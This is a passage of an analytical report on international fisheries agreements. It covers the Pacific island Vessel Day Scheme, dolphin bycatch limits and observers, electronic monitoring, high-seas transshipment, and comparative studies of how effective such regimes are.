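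The members also agreed not to sell a fishing day to a distant-water fleet for less than a benchmark price, which has been $8,000 for many years. PINA reports that days usually sell for $8,000 to $10,000, though some fleets pay more for the best waters.

Any two members can transfer days between themselves, and they may settle a year's transfers as late as the following January. Several members with small zones also put equal numbers of days into a pool and auction them. The buyer can use a pool day in any of those members' zones, which makes the day more valuable when the fish move.

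### Licence conditions on the high seas

From 2010, PNA's members required purse seiners they licensed to stay out of pockets of high seas enclosed by the members' zones. A company that didn't comply would lose access to the richest skipjack waters. The region's tuna commission, the WCPFC, closed two of the pockets at the same time, so the licences were not the only thing keeping vessels out.

The effect was immediate. WCPFC's *Catch and Effort Data Summaries to Support Discussions on the Tropical Tuna* (2026) records 9,494 purse seine days on the tropical high seas in 2009 and 1,441 in 2010. But fishing in the members' zones rose by 11,181 days in the same year, more than the drop on the high seas. The boats seem to have moved to waters where they had to pay to fish, which was good for revenue but did little to protect the tuna.

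### What the islands earned

The members' revenue rose from $60 million in 2010 to almost $400 million in 2015, according to FiskerForum. *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2025), a report by the government of Kiribati, gives $160 million for 2010 and $502 million for 2024. The two sources probably count different payments, since access to the islands' waters also brings in longline fees and money from a treaty with the United States. Even with the higher starting figure, revenue more than tripled. Most of the growth came early, however. If the two sources' figures are comparable, the rise from almost $400 million in 2015 to $502 million in 2024 was slower than US inflation.

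Higher tuna prices helped at first. The world price depends partly on demand for canned tuna and on catches elsewhere, so Maurice Brownjohn, PNA's commercial manager, overstated the scheme's effect when he credited it with raising the price from $450 a tonne to more than $2,000 (RNZ 2013). But price can't explain the later growth in revenue. The members earned $240 million in 2013, when tuna sold for over $2,000 a tonne, and twice as much in 2024, when the monthly price of frozen skipjack in Thailand, where most of the catch goes for canning, never rose above $1,740.

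In Kiribati, for example, fishing revenue was generally below A$50 million a year before 2012, even in years with large catches. It later reached A$150 million to A$200 million, and was A$210 million in 2024. The table gives the catch in Kiribati's waters, the value of that catch in US dollars, and licence fees as a share of that value. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Year | Catch (thousand tonnes) | Catch value ($ million) | Fees as share of value | Fees ($ million) |
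|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 648 | 929 | 16.7% | 155 |
| 2016 | 414 | 699 | 16.8% | 117 |
| 2017 | 386 | 730 | 18.2% | 133 |
| 2018 | 402 | 683 | 19.6% | 134 |
| 2019 | 690 | 1,030 | 15.4% | 159 |
| 2020 | 354 | 535 | 26.5% | 142 |
| 2021 | 356 | 528 | 23.4% | 124 |
| 2022 | 238 | 448 | 21.4% | 96 |
| 2023 | 590 | 1,143 | 12.7% | 145 |
| 2024 | 260 | 444 | 29.8% | 132 |

Fees rose from 12.7% to 29.8% of the catch value in 2024 because the catch lost 61% of its value. The fees themselves fell slightly, so the higher share is not a sign of better bargaining. Fees came to 17% of the catch value over the first five years and 21% over the last five, while average yearly fee income fell from about $140 million to $128 million.

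The table is better evidence that Kiribati's income from fishing is stable. Companies pay for the right to fish and bear most of the risk of a poor catch, so this income varies much less than the value of the fish. This matters because fishing fees supplied more than 70% of the government's revenue from about 2014, peaking near 80% in 2015. The share has since fallen as taxes and investment income have grown.

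Selling together also helped Kiribati resist large customers. Talks with the European Union stalled in 2017 over whether European boats would have to buy days. In 2023 the EU accepted the day system as the basis for its access.

### What Tokelau lost by leaving

Tokelau joined with a limit of 1,000 days. According to letters that Johnson obtained, the other members ended its participation after New Zealand took closer control of Tokelau's fisheries, because they didn't want an outside government to see their confidential information. New Zealand's foreign ministry told PMN News that nothing material had changed (*Tokelau loses key fisheries access as New Zealand takes over management*, 2026).

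New Zealand officials say Tokelau lost more than 60% of its fishing revenue between February and June 2026. Islands Business' *Tokelau loses more than 60% of fishing revenue after PNA expulsion* estimates the loss at close to NZ$9 million, but that figure is 60% of a full year's revenue. If the income normally arrives evenly through the year, the loss over those five months was closer to NZ$4 million.

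Tokelau still controls access to the same waters, so the loss can't be due entirely to the fish. WCPFC counted only 244 days of purse seine fishing there in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Much of Tokelau's income therefore seems to have come from days it traded to other members or sold to boats that used them elsewhere. Without partners, it can sell only the right to fish in its own zone.

The early rise in revenue, the weak tuna price in 2024 and Tokelau's loss are together strong evidence that the scheme raised the islands' income.

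### How many days the boats fished

The case that it limited fishing is much weaker. The table gives purse seine days from WCPFC's records.

| Waters | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA members' zones | 32,977 | 44,158 | 47,311 | 30,885 | 32,745 |
| Their archipelagic waters | 7,347 | 6,214 | 8,593 | 3,785 | 7,209 |
| Tropical high seas | 9,494 | 1,441 | 1,478 | 8,172 | 7,710 |
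| Whole region | 52,960 | 54,840 | 59,763 | 46,717 | 51,289 |

The figures aren't fully consistent over time. Some fleets stopped reporting days in transit after 2011, which accounts for part of the later fall, and the early high-seas figures leave out many Philippine boats. WCPFC's definition of a day may also differ from PNA's.

The members' limit of 44,033 days is close to the number fished in 2010 and a third higher than the number fished in 2009. Boats exceeded the limit in 2011, but since 2015 it hasn't restrained them, because they have never used more than about 37,000 days a year in the members' zones. In 2025 they used 74% of the limit. Fishing in archipelagic waters, which the scheme doesn't count, has almost doubled since 2015.

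The price of a fishing day may have restrained fishing more than the limit on days did. The 2014 consultants argued that the daily fee works as a tax on fishing. In the hypothetical open-access fishery, a fee that adds half to the cost of a day at sea raises the stock at which boats break even from 200,000 tonnes to 300,000. The fleet then fishes an eighth less but lands 84,000 tonnes a year instead of 64,000, and the owner of the waters collects the fee. The fee can have these effects only where boats have to pay it.

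Officials at PNA's annual meeting in March 2026 heard that the key tuna stocks were healthy (PNA (2026)). But the consultants had already judged skipjack underexploited in 2014, so its present health is poor evidence that limiting fishing days saved it.

### Effort creep at 3% a year

A limit on days also restricts the catch less as crews and equipment improve. If the catch per day rises by a fraction g each year, after n years it is (1 + g)ⁿ times as large. At an assumed 3% a year, a boat that once caught 30 tonnes a day catches 40.3 tonnes after ten years, or 34% more. The increase would be 10% at 1% a year and 63% at 5%.

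To cancel out ten years of creep at 3% a year, the members would have had to lower their limit from 44,033 days to about 32,800. Boats fished almost exactly that many days in 2025. If the assumed rate is right, the fleet could have caught as much in 2025 as it would have caught in 2015 by using every day the limit allowed.

If members observe effort creep that harms the fishery, the rules require them to act, for example by restricting vessel size or fish aggregating devices. But PNA's *VDS Review*, the 2025 terms of reference for a new independent study, reports that yearly reviews of effort creep have been inconclusive. Catch per day also rises when skipjack are plentiful, so it is hard to tell whether better boats caused an increase. The document also notes that the number of vessels has fallen while the total catch has stayed broadly the same. Effort creep would produce that pattern,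 but so could fuller use of each boat.

The 2014 consultants wanted the members to study limits on catch instead, similar to the catch shares used for halibut. A catch limit removes effort creep, because a faster boat only fills its quota sooner. But catch is harder to check than fishing days, because a satellite can show where a purse seiner spent its day, but someone has to see the fish to check the catch. Every licensed purse seiner already has to carry an observer, which makes a catch limit more practical here than in most distant fisheries.

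### The danger of a buyer's market

PNA ordered the new study because its members feared that weaknesses in the scheme were reducing the value of access. The total had stayed the same for ten years. Many days went unused each year, and several members had trouble selling theirs, which can tempt sellers to cut prices. Some feared that the scheme was becoming a "buyer's market".

Lower totals would make days scarce again, and selling 35,000 days would cost the members little if boats use fewer than that anyway. But a member that has few boats this year may need its spare days when the tuna return, and wouldn't want to give up its share of the days. The 2014 consultants were also unsure how many days would bring in the most revenue, and their estimate ranged from 32,000 to 67,000.

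Some members already sell days for less than $8,000. Under the Federated States of Micronesia Arrangement, a separate 1995 agreement, a member can sponsor a boat and sell it days at a discount. The boat may use those days in the other participating members' zones for an additional fee. Suppose a sponsor sells 1,000 days at $5,000 each and the boats use them all in a neighbour's waters. The sponsor earns $5 million, while the neighbour receives only the additional fees and may be left with 1,000 days of its own that it can't sell.

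The sponsor may have a good reason for the discount, since cheap days can persuade a company to employ local crews or process fish on shore. If the local wages, taxes and profits are worth more than the $3 million it gave up in fees, the sponsor gains overall. But the neighbour bears part of the cost. In 2014 the consultants advised charging every purse seiner at least the benchmark price, but in March 2026 officials were working to strengthen the arrangement to attract more investment.

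Fishing on the high seas is cheaper still, since no boat has to buy a PNA day there. WCPFC sets tight limits for most distant-water fleets but none for boats registered in small island states. In 2025, boats flying the flags of PNA members fished 2,742 days on the tropical high seas. Boats from the Philippines, which has its own allowance, fished 3,733 days, and all other fleets together fished fewer than 800. PNA members could charge their own boats for these days more easily than they could charge foreign boats, but that would reduce the advantage they offer companies that use their flags.

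The draft of the new study was due in August 2026 for comment by the members and PNA's office. Ministers and leaders are to receive the final version in 2027. Officials adopted the 2027 limit and the national allocations in March 2026, before the draft was due.

### When the tuna move

Skipjack follow warm water. In El Niño years, when the central Pacific warms, they spread east into Kiribati's zones, and in La Niña years they retreat west towards Papua New Guinea. Kiribati's catch was 238,000 tonnes in 2022, during La Niña, and 590,000 tonnes in 2023, when El Niño had begun.

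Trading lets the members adjust to these swings. When fish move from one state's waters to another's, the first state can transfer its days to the second, and both earn something. Trading works less well because several members refuse to accept days that a company bought elsewhere. Demand has fallen for several years even for the pool's days, which usually sold at a premium.

A lasting shift would be harder to handle. Some climate projections show skipjack moving east as the ocean warms. Under the 2014 formula, a western member with 30% of both the fishing and the tuna would receive 13,210 of the 44,033 days. If both shares fell to 20%, it would receive 8,807, a loss of $35 million a year at the benchmark price. A yearly formula at least makes the change gradual and avoids the kind of dispute that arose over mackerel in the Northeast Atlantic. The long-lasting shares that the consultants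 recommended would protect the western member for longer, but an eastern member with more fish would then have to buy days from it.

No formula for dividing fishing days helps if the tuna leave the members' zones altogether. The members could still divide 44,033 days among themselves, but operators who find the fish on the high seas would have no reason to buy those days.

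## Observers on tuna vessels

Satellite tracking doesn't show what comes up in a net, so fisheries commissions put observers on board. The observers record the catch and any breach of the rules, but they have no power to stop the fishing. Their clearest success is in the eastern Pacific, where they count dead dolphins.

### Why the nets killed dolphins

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim beneath herds of dolphins. Dolphins surface to breathe, so a crew can spot the herd from miles away. Speedboats chase the dolphins until they bunch together, and the ship lays a net about a mile long around them. Fishermen call this making a set. The crew then closes the bottom of the net, trapping the tuna and dolphins together. The dolphins could jump over the floats but rarely do. As the crew hauls in the net, the space inside shrinks, and dolphins caught in the mesh or under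 a fold of netting drown.

Around 1960, captains found a way to release the dolphins. With much of the net already on board, the ship reverses, which pulls the far edge of the net under water so that the dolphins can slip out over it, while the tuna mostly stay deeper. A panel of fine mesh at that end, which fishermen added in the early 1970s, keeps snouts and flippers from catching, and crew members in rafts free any dolphins left behind. A skilled crew usually loses none, but a strong current, a broken winch or nightfall can lead to hundreds of dolphin deaths in a single set.

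American boats killed more than 300,000 dolphins in 1972, the year Congress passed a law to protect marine mammals. Observers, gear rules and shrinking quotas cut the American figure to around 20,000 by the end of the decade. Many owners then re-registered their boats in other countries, while Mexico and others built up their own fleets. In 1986, boats from all countries killed about 133,000 dolphins. The American boats shared a limit of 20,500 that year, and when they reached it in October, even careful captains had to stop setting nets around dolphins.

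### A limit for each vessel

In 1992 the fishing states agreed on a voluntary programme with individual limits, which started the following year. They later turned it into a treaty, the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, in force since 1999. It works in five steps:

1. Every purse seiner that can carry more than 363 tonnes of fish takes an observer on every trip. Smaller ones may not set on dolphins at all. At least half of each country's observers work for the IATTC, the region's tuna commission, and the rest for national programmes.
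2. The parties cap dolphin deaths at 5,000 a year for the whole fleet, with a much lower cap for each dolphin population.
3. They divide almost all of the cap among the qualified boats that ask for a share. If 98 boats divide 4,900 deaths equally, each has a limit of 50.
4. A boat that reaches its limit must stop setting on dolphins for the rest of the year, though it may catch tuna in other ways. If it goes over, the parties deduct one and a half times the excess from its later limits.
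5. A review panel of governments, environmental groups and tuna companies goes through the observers' reports. It refers possible infractions, such as a set after dark or a missing rescue raft, to the flag state, which investigates and reports back.

The individual limit gives a captain the same kind of incentive that halibut quotas gave skippers, because avoiding dolphin deaths now protects his own season. The limit matters even to a boat that normally kills very few dolphins, since one disastrous set can use up its allowance for the year.

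### What brought the deaths down?

These are the IATTC's estimates, rounded to the nearest hundred. The IATTC extrapolated its 1980s figures from the minority of trips that had observers, so they are less certain than the later counts.

| Year | Dolphin deaths | Sets on dolphins | Deaths per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 99,200 | 13,300 | 7.5 |
| 1988 | 78,900 | 11,200 | 7.0 |
| 1989 | 97,000 | 12,800 | 7.6 |
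| 1990 | 52,500 | 11,000 | 4.8 |
| 1991 | 27,300 | 9,700 | 2.8 |
| 1992 | 15,500 | 10,400 | 1.5 |
| 1993 | 3,600 | 7,000 | 0.5 |
| 1998 | 1,900 | 10,600 | 0.2 |
| 2003 | 1,500 | 13,800 | 0.1 |
| 2018 | 800 | 9,800 | 0.1 |

Boats made slightly more sets on dolphins in 2003 than in 1987 but killed 98% fewer dolphins. Almost all of the lasting improvement therefore came from how crews handled the net, rather than from setting on dolphins less often. But the reversing manoeuvre and the fine-mesh panel had both been around for years by 1987. Crews everywhere could have used them well and many didn't, so it is more useful to ask what made those crews start using them well.

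Dolphin deaths per set had already fallen by 80% between 1989 and 1992, so vessel limits can't be the whole explanation. In those years observer coverage grew from a minority of trips to nearly all, and IATTC staff used the observers' reports to find captains with poor records and retrain them. The American market was closing at the same time. In 1988 television viewers saw dolphins dying in film that the biologist Sam LaBudde had shot while working undercover on a Panamanian boat. In April 1990 the three biggest American canners stopped buying tuna caught by setting on dolphins, and the United States soon banned such imports from Mexico and several other countries.

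The vessel limits probably account for much of the next drop in dolphin deaths. Deaths per set fell by another two-thirds in 1993, the first year of the limits, and total deaths were less than a fifth of the 19,500 that the agreement allowed. Observers alone don't explain the drop, since they had sailed on part of the fleet throughout the 1980s with little effect on boats that faced no penalties. But the limits would not have worked without observers, because captains reporting their own dolphin deaths would have had good reason to undercount them.

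The market ban seems to have mattered most as a reason to negotiate. It didn't stop boats from setting nets around dolphins, since they could sell their tuna in Latin America and Europe, and the number of these sets had recovered by 1998. The ban also didn't reward captains for releasing dolphins, because a boat that encircles them can't use the American "dolphin-safe" label whether it releases every one or drowns fifty. Mexico fought the labelling rules at the WTO for a decade and lost in 2018. Some boats switched to setting nets around floating objects, where they catch more young tuna and sharks.

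Observers recorded fewer than 1,000 dolphin deaths a year from 2011 to 2019. The dolphins have done less well than those figures suggest. American surveys up to 2006 found no clear recovery in the most depleted populations. Observers count only the bodies they see, so they may miss calves that die later after losing their mothers in the chase, and adults that die of exhaustion.

### Full coverage and 5% coverage in the western Pacific

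In the western Pacific, the WCPFC has required an observer on nearly every purse seine trip in tropical waters since 2010, apart from a suspension during the pandemic. For longliners, it requires only 5% observer coverage. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts calls this insufficient (Pravda.ru, 2026). The Earth Island Institute, which led the American dolphin campaign, wants 20%, according to PINA's *Earth Island Institute urges WCPFC to require 20 percent observer coverage* (2026).

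For common fish, 5% can be enough. If a fleet makes 1,000 trips, observers on 50 of them can estimate the average tuna catch to within roughly 14%, provided the trips are a random sample and the catch varies about as much as its average. Rare events are different. Say that ten of the 1,000 trips each kill one whale. The chance that observers miss all ten is

(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 60%

If observers see no deaths, the fleet's estimate is zero. If they see one, which happens 32% of the time, scientists multiply it by 20 and report 20 dead whales. The estimate can't be the true figure of ten, because it is always a multiple of 20. With 20% coverage, the chance of missing every death falls to 11%.

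Increasing coverage does much less to correct the error from crews who behave better when watched. If a fleet kills two sharks for their fins on each observed trip and ten on each unobserved trip, then at 5% coverage it kills 9,600 sharks over 1,000 trips, but extrapolating from the observers' counts gives 2,000. At 20% coverage it kills 8,400, and the estimate is still 2,000. Only covering every trip closes the gap, because crews then have no unobserved trips on which to behave differently. That is why the dolphin scheme could rely on crews behaving well in front of observers, but the same behaviour biases the data when scientists sample longline trips.

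Tuna longliners sometimes hide the sharks they catch. In The Standard's *'Cruel, wasteful'*, an Indonesian who worked on a Chinese longliner in the Atlantic recalls that the crew delayed unloading fins in Dakar when police were around. He was describing a port rather than a trip with an observer, but crews have the same incentive to hide fins from observers. In July 2026, police from Tuvalu boarded the Chinese longliner *Lu Rong Yuan Yu 138* from a Sea Shepherd ship and saw its crew throwing shark carcasses overboard. Selby (2026), in *Tuvalu deploys conservation NGO to arrest Chinese longliner*, reports that the vessel's records, which went back months, mentioned no sharks. The vessel had also been broadcasting an impossible position.

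### Bribes, threats and missing observers

An observer lives for weeks among people whose income may depend on what he writes. If a captain is about to lose half a year of dolphin sets worth $1 million to the vessel's owner, the owner could offer the observer several years' pay to leave two dolphin deaths off the form and still profit. Analysts can look for reports with implausibly few deaths given the weather, the gear and the captain's record, but a suspicious pattern doesn't prove a bribe.

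Threatening an observer costs less than bribing one. Keith Davis, an American observer, vanished in 2015 from a cargo ship that was collecting tuna off Peru, and nobody has established what happened to him. Eritara Aati Kaierua of Kiribati died on a Taiwanese purse seiner in 2020. A first examination pointed to a blow to the head, but a later one attributed his death to natural causes, which his family disputed. The WCPFC now requires a vessel that loses an observer overboard to stop fishing at once and search for at least 72 hours. Observers must also have their own means of calling for help. These rules make a disappearance more expensive for the owner, but the crew are still usually the only witnesses.

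Bubba Cook of the campaign group Sharks Pacific warned in PINA's *WCPFC urged to strengthen accountability for fisheries observer safety* (2026) that observers may stop reporting incidents if they lose confidence that their reports will be handled properly. That handling depends largely on the flag state, which investigates its own vessel. At the commission's December 2026 session, members disagreed over how much of the observer's record to send with the first request for an investigation. Most wanted to send only the records relevant to the alleged offence and let the investigating government ask for more, according to PINA's *WCPFC seeks stronger action on fishing violations reported by observers* (2026). That limits how much data is shared, but someone has to judge relevance before the investigation, and a pattern may show only in the full record of a trip.

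Regional employment helps with some of this. An observer employed by an international body, or by an island state whose waters the vessel needs to enter, doesn't depend on the vessel's owner or flag state for the next contract. Most observers on Pacific purse seiners come from the island states. Longline observers more often come from the flag state's programme, so the same government may hire the observer, hold the data and decide whether to prosecute.

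### Cameras

Electronic monitoring replaces or supplements the observer with cameras, a satellite position recorder and sensors that show when the fishing gear is running. British Columbia has used it since 2006 on boats that fish for halibut and other groundfish with hooks. Cameras record every haul, but reviewers watch only a random tenth of the hauls and compare what they see with the skipper's logbook. The logbook is accepted if the two agree; otherwise, the owner may have to pay for a review of the whole trip.

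This deals with both problems left by 5% coverage. If a skipper falsifies his log for 20 hauls, there is only a 12% chance that reviewers will check none of them, and he can't behave better on just the hauls they will check, because reviewers pick them later. Australia put cameras on its tuna longliners in 2015, and crews then reported more discarded fish and more encounters with protected animals. The earlier logbooks had probably left many out, since seabirds and turtles are unlikely to have suddenly become more common.

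In trials alongside human observers, cameras have generally done well at counting large fish brought on deck. They do worse with small, similar-looking species and with sharks that the crew cuts loose beside the hull. A camera can't collect the ear bones that biologists use to tell a fish's age, and a crew can leave a lens dirty. Whoever holds the footage controls what others learn from it, so cameras don't solve the problem of flag states owning the data.

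The WCPFC had adopted minimum standards for electronic monitoring by the end of 2024. They specify how a system should work but don't require longliners to install one. A group with an American chair spent 2026 refining the standards, aiming to put them into practice in late 2026 or late 2027.

### Transfers at sea

A longliner can stay at sea for months by transferring its catch to a refrigerated cargo ship, a practice called transshipment. The cargo ship also brings fuel, food and new crew. An observer on the cargo ship can count the tuna transferred but can't tell where the longliner caught it weeks earlier, and fish from many boats end up in the same hold.

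The WCPFC generally requires purse seiners to make such transfers in port. In 2009 it also banned longliners from transferring fish on the high seas, unless their government finds that using a port is "impracticable". Guidelines on what that means were due by 2012, but members never adopted any, so each flag state has decided for its own fleet, with no common standard of evidence.

A study published in November 2026 tested the claim that ports are too far away. It used satellite tracks of 1,644 transfers between 486 fishing vessels and six cargo ships from May 2020 to March 2026. The researchers could compare distances for 1,277 of the transfers. In 41% of these, a suitable port was at least as close as the cargo ship, according to a press release on Media OutReach Newswire (2026). In 19%, the fishing vessel sailed more than three times as far to the cargo ship as it would have to port. Five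 of the eight busiest transfer areas lay within 550 nautical miles of a Pacific island port, a little over two days' sailing at 10 knots. The study found no link between fuel prices and where the transfers took place.

The Marshall Islands' fisheries authority, which produced the study with the tracking firm Starboard Maritime Intelligence, has a stake in the result. The country has led the push for a ban, and Islands Business' *Closing the high-seas shadow zone* (2026) notes that its capital, Majuro, is among the ports that would gain fees and jobs from more landings. The study's six cargo ships may not represent the whole trade. Distance is also only one drawback of a port call, since a boat may have to queue to unload or make a long trip back to the fish.

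Accounts of the results also differ. Greenpeace's briefing, as described in PINA's *Greenpeace calls for end to high-seas transshipment in Pacific* (2026), adds the 19% to the 41%, making a port practicable in 60% of cases, but the press release doesn't combine them. Even 41% is hard to reconcile with a rule that allows transfers only as an exception, although it doesn't show that every exemption is unjustified.

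Pacific island governments went into the December session in Port Vila, Vanuatu, with a proposal to prohibit high-seas transfers until the commission adopts guidelines (Pravda.ru's *WCPFC to adopt first bigeye tuna procedure* (2026)). Governments that want transfers to continue currently benefit from the lack of guidelines. Under the proposal, they would need guidelines before transfers could resume, so they have little reason to accept it, and the commission works mainly by consensus.

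The United States, the EU and France had said they supported ending the practice, but a working group on reform had disbanded two years earlier. The commission's outgoing chair, Josie Tamate, urged delegates not to delay the matter again, according to Islands Business' *High stakes in Port Vila as WCPFC Chair pushes for tuna* (2026). Reports from 5 December, the last scheduled day, mention no agreement to change the rule. Greenpeace was still calling for a phase-out, and members still disagreed about how much of an observer's record to share.

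## Why some fisheries agreements worked better than others

Observers on every large tuna boat helped reduce dolphin deaths in the eastern Pacific. Every krill vessel also carries observers, but CCAMLR's members can't agree on where those vessels should fish. The table compares the ten cases on the features that seemed to matter most.

| Case | Claimants | Who can exclude outsiders | Agreed shares? | Can anyone verify the catch? | How a member exits or blocks | Penalty | Stock and income |
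|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific halibut | 2 states | Both, in their own zones | Yes among vessels; disputed between states | Yes in port; poorly for discards | Either state can refuse a limit | Lost quota, confiscation | Smaller stock; better prices and safer work |
| WTO subsidy rules | 166 members | Nobody | No | Partly, from governments' reports | Stay out, or withhold consensus | Trade dispute | Too early to tell |
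| Bluefin tuna | About 55 in ICCAT; fewer in the CCSBT | Importers, by refusing undocumented fish | Yes, with frequent disputes | Poorly at first, much better now | Withhold consensus | Smaller quota, refused imports | Growing stocks; larger legal catches |
| Turbot off Newfoundland | Canada, the EU, Russia, Japan and others | Canada, inside 200 miles only | By vote, then by a separate deal | Poorly before 1995 | Object | Up to the flag state, apart from one seizure | Stock needed a rebuilding plan by 2003 |
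| Northeast Atlantic mackerel | 7 parties | Each, in its own zone only | No | Mostly | Set its own quota | Port and trade bans by some parties | Stock near the danger level; lost eco-label |
| Indian Ocean tuna under coastal flags | Many coastal and distant-water states | Coastal states, in their own zones | Partly, by flag | By flag, but poorly by owner | Object; owners can change flag | Mainly up to the flag state | Effect on stock unclear; owners keep much of their catch |
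| Patagonian toothfish | 27 CCAMLR members, plus poachers | Coastal states near islands; ports and importers elsewhere | Few licensed firms | Yes, for licensed ships | Poachers change flag or port | Seizure, refused landing, lower price | Illegal catch down over 90%; licensed firms gained |
| Antarctic krill | 27 CCAMLR members | Nobody on the high seas | No, one common limit | Yes | Veto | Early closure for everyone | Stable stock; concentrated fishing, shorter season |
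| Vessel Day Scheme | 8 island states | Each, in its own zone | Yes, by formula | Yes for days, by satellite | Leave, or sell days cheaply | Lost days, removal from the register | Healthy skipjack; revenue more than tripled |
| Dolphins in tuna nets | Eastern Pacific fishing states | Nobody, though canners can refuse the tuna | Yes, a death limit per vessel | Yes, on every large boat | Leave, or sell elsewhere | No more sets on dolphins that year | Deaths down 99%; recovery of dolphins unclear |

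The halibut quotas, the Vessel Day Scheme, the toothfish controls and the dolphin limits have the clearest results. In all four, someone other than the vessel's owner could check what a particular vessel did and quickly make a breach expensive for the owner. Much less happened where only the flag state could punish a breach, as with turbot.

Verification alone is not enough. Governments know fairly well how much mackerel they catch, but they openly overfish it because they have never agreed on each country's share. The power to keep others out of a fishery is not enough either, as Canada's race for halibut showed.

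The number of claimants explains less about whether an agreement succeeds than the game-theory models suggest. Seven parties have failed to divide the mackerel for almost twenty years, while ICCAT's much larger membership agreed to cut the bluefin catch. That comparison somewhat overstates ICCAT's achievement, because a few members hold most of the bluefin quota. Ten cases picked for their lessons can only suggest a pattern, and a fair test would need more agreements.

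### Healthy stocks, higher incomes and fair shares

The table's last column combines results that can occur separately. The Vessel Day Scheme raised incomes without limiting fishing much, and halibut owners got better prices while the stock shrank. CCAMLR's members agree on little, but krill is still plentiful, mainly because the catch is tiny.

A bluefin quota based on past catches can rebuild the stock and still seem unfair to latecomers. Most measures of success leave out fairness. Researchers often compare an agreement with the "collective optimum", which *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) defines as the point where no party can gain without another losing. A fishery in which one state kept all the profit could meet that standard.

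An unfair division may also undermine the agreement. Young (2011) reviews three decades of research in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* and concludes that international bodies have few means of enforcement, so they struggle to get lasting compliance from states that consider the rules unfair. In the mackerel dispute, for example, Iceland had no reason to respect a division that the others had made before treating it as a full party.

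### How the Oslo-Seattle project rated its fisheries

The Oslo-Seattle project is the broadest test of whether malign problems defeat cooperation. It covered 14 international regimes, meaning treaties together with the rules and bodies built on them. The researchers split these regimes into phases and components to get 44 cases, 37 of which could be used to study effectiveness. Several cases may come from one treaty, so they are not fully independent.

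The Oslo-Seattle Project's index of how malign a problem was covered more than competition for the same fish. According to the project's notes on its database, a moderately malign problem scored 3 on the basic scale, and a strongly malign one, in which states compete to a significant degree, scored 4. To build the fuller index, the researchers added a point to problems with either score if the activity was lopsided between states, and another if the same states opposed each other on issue after issue. A moderately malign problem with both features therefore scored 5, more than a strongly malign one with neither.

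In the project's book, Miles (2002) and his co-authors rated Pacific tuna management effective, the management of high-seas salmon in the North Pacific mixed, and the International Whaling Commission and CCAMLR ineffective. Of the nine non-fishing regimes ranked in the book's summary, three were rated effective, three mixed and three ineffective. Fisheries look slightly worse, but four cases are too few to show that fish are harder to manage than pollution.

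The ratings also reflect conditions when they were made. The tuna rating predates the Vessel Day Scheme, and CCAMLR's poor rating predates most of the fall in toothfish poaching. A researcher rating CCAMLR today would probably score toothfish and krill separately.

Across all the project's cases, malignancy alone was a weak predictor of effectiveness. Breitmeier and his co-authors report that its correlation with either measure of effectiveness averaged about −0.1 after they controlled for other factors one at a time. For uncertainty about the problem, the averages were −0.36 with changed behaviour and −0.31 with closeness to the best outcome. Results were far worse when a problem was both malign and poorly understood than when it was only one of these. The odds of significant improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (a 95% chance) when capable institutions dealt with a well-understood problem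 that wasn't malign, but 1 to 8 (11%) when weak institutions faced a malign, poorly understood one.

Malignancy was more strongly correlated with outcomes in a second database of 23 regimes. Its average correlation was −0.27 with the regime's contribution to compliance and −0.31 with the regime's contribution to improving the problem, so it would be wrong to dismiss malignancy. Good knowledge appears to help, but the mackerel case suggests that it can't be relied on.

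### What an effectiveness score rewards

Young gives the formula behind many such ratings:

E = (actual result − result without the regime) / (best possible result − result without the regime)

In the earlier model, ten states fishing independently earn 33% of the best joint profit. If an agreement raises this to 60%, it closes 27 of the 67 missing percentage points, for a score of 0.40. Two states earn 89% without an agreement. If an agreement raises this to 95%, it closes 6 of the 11 missing points, for a score of 0.55. The first agreement gets the lower score even though it adds more than four times as much profit, measured as a share of the best possible.

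Two of the three numbers in the formula are also estimates of outcomes that never happened. According to *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, the Oslo-Seattle researchers looked for the best outside sources on the collective optimum and used the case specialist's judgement where there were none. A specialist who already considers a treaty a failure may set its optimum higher. The scores are more useful for sorting regimes into broad groups than for ranking two with similar scores.

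### Good rules and healthy stocks

Scoring only RFMOs avoids some of the problems of comparing fish with pollution. A 2010 evaluation graded 18 of them on how well their rules met a standard of good practice and on the condition of their stocks. They averaged 57% for their rules and 49% for their stocks, about two-thirds of which were depleted or overexploited. That is a poor record, but many of those stocks were already in trouble before the organisations adopted modern rules.

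The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF 2013), which tuna companies helped set up, scored the management systems of four tuna commissions, with 80 as the pass mark.

| | ICCAT | WCPFC | IATTC | IOTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term objectives | 60 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Decision-making | 90 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Compliance and enforcement | 75 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Overall, including other items | 76.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.3 |

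Most of the gap comes from the first row. If ICCAT had scored 100 for its long-term objectives and nothing else had changed, its total would have been 81.8, a pass. Yet eastern bluefin was already recovering under ICCAT, while the WCPFC had not yet adopted its first management procedure. Clear objectives are useful, but a commission can adopt them without reducing catches.

In stock assessments since 2010, scientists found that fishing pressure on tuna and billfish, such as marlin and swordfish, had eased from the late 2000s and that many stocks were rebuilding. Sharks that the same boats catch kept declining. The commissions and the oceans were the same, so neither can explain the difference. Two other things could explain it. Commissions set limits for the main tuna species long before they did much for sharks, and sharks breed far more slowly.

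FAO's 2025 review of the world's marine stocks shows the same pattern on a larger scale. It classes 64.5% of stocks as fished within sustainable levels. For the main tuna and similar species the figure is 87%, and the sustainable stocks supply 99% of the group's landings. The figure is 57% for highly migratory sharks and only 29% for deep-sea species, many of which live on the high seas. RFMOs manage fish in all these groups, so an RFMO doesn't guarantee a healthy stock. The tuna figures don't prove good management either, because a stock that fleets have never fished hard also counts as sustainable.

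### The fish and the market

Biology probably explains much of why agreements on tuna worked better than those on deep-sea fish. Skipjack grow fast and spawn young, so a mistake in one year's catch limit does only modest harm. Many deep-sea species take decades to mature, and a fleet can remove most of a stock before scientists have assessed it. But biology can't explain the sudden falls in dolphin deaths and in poaching off Kerguelen, because the animals had not changed.

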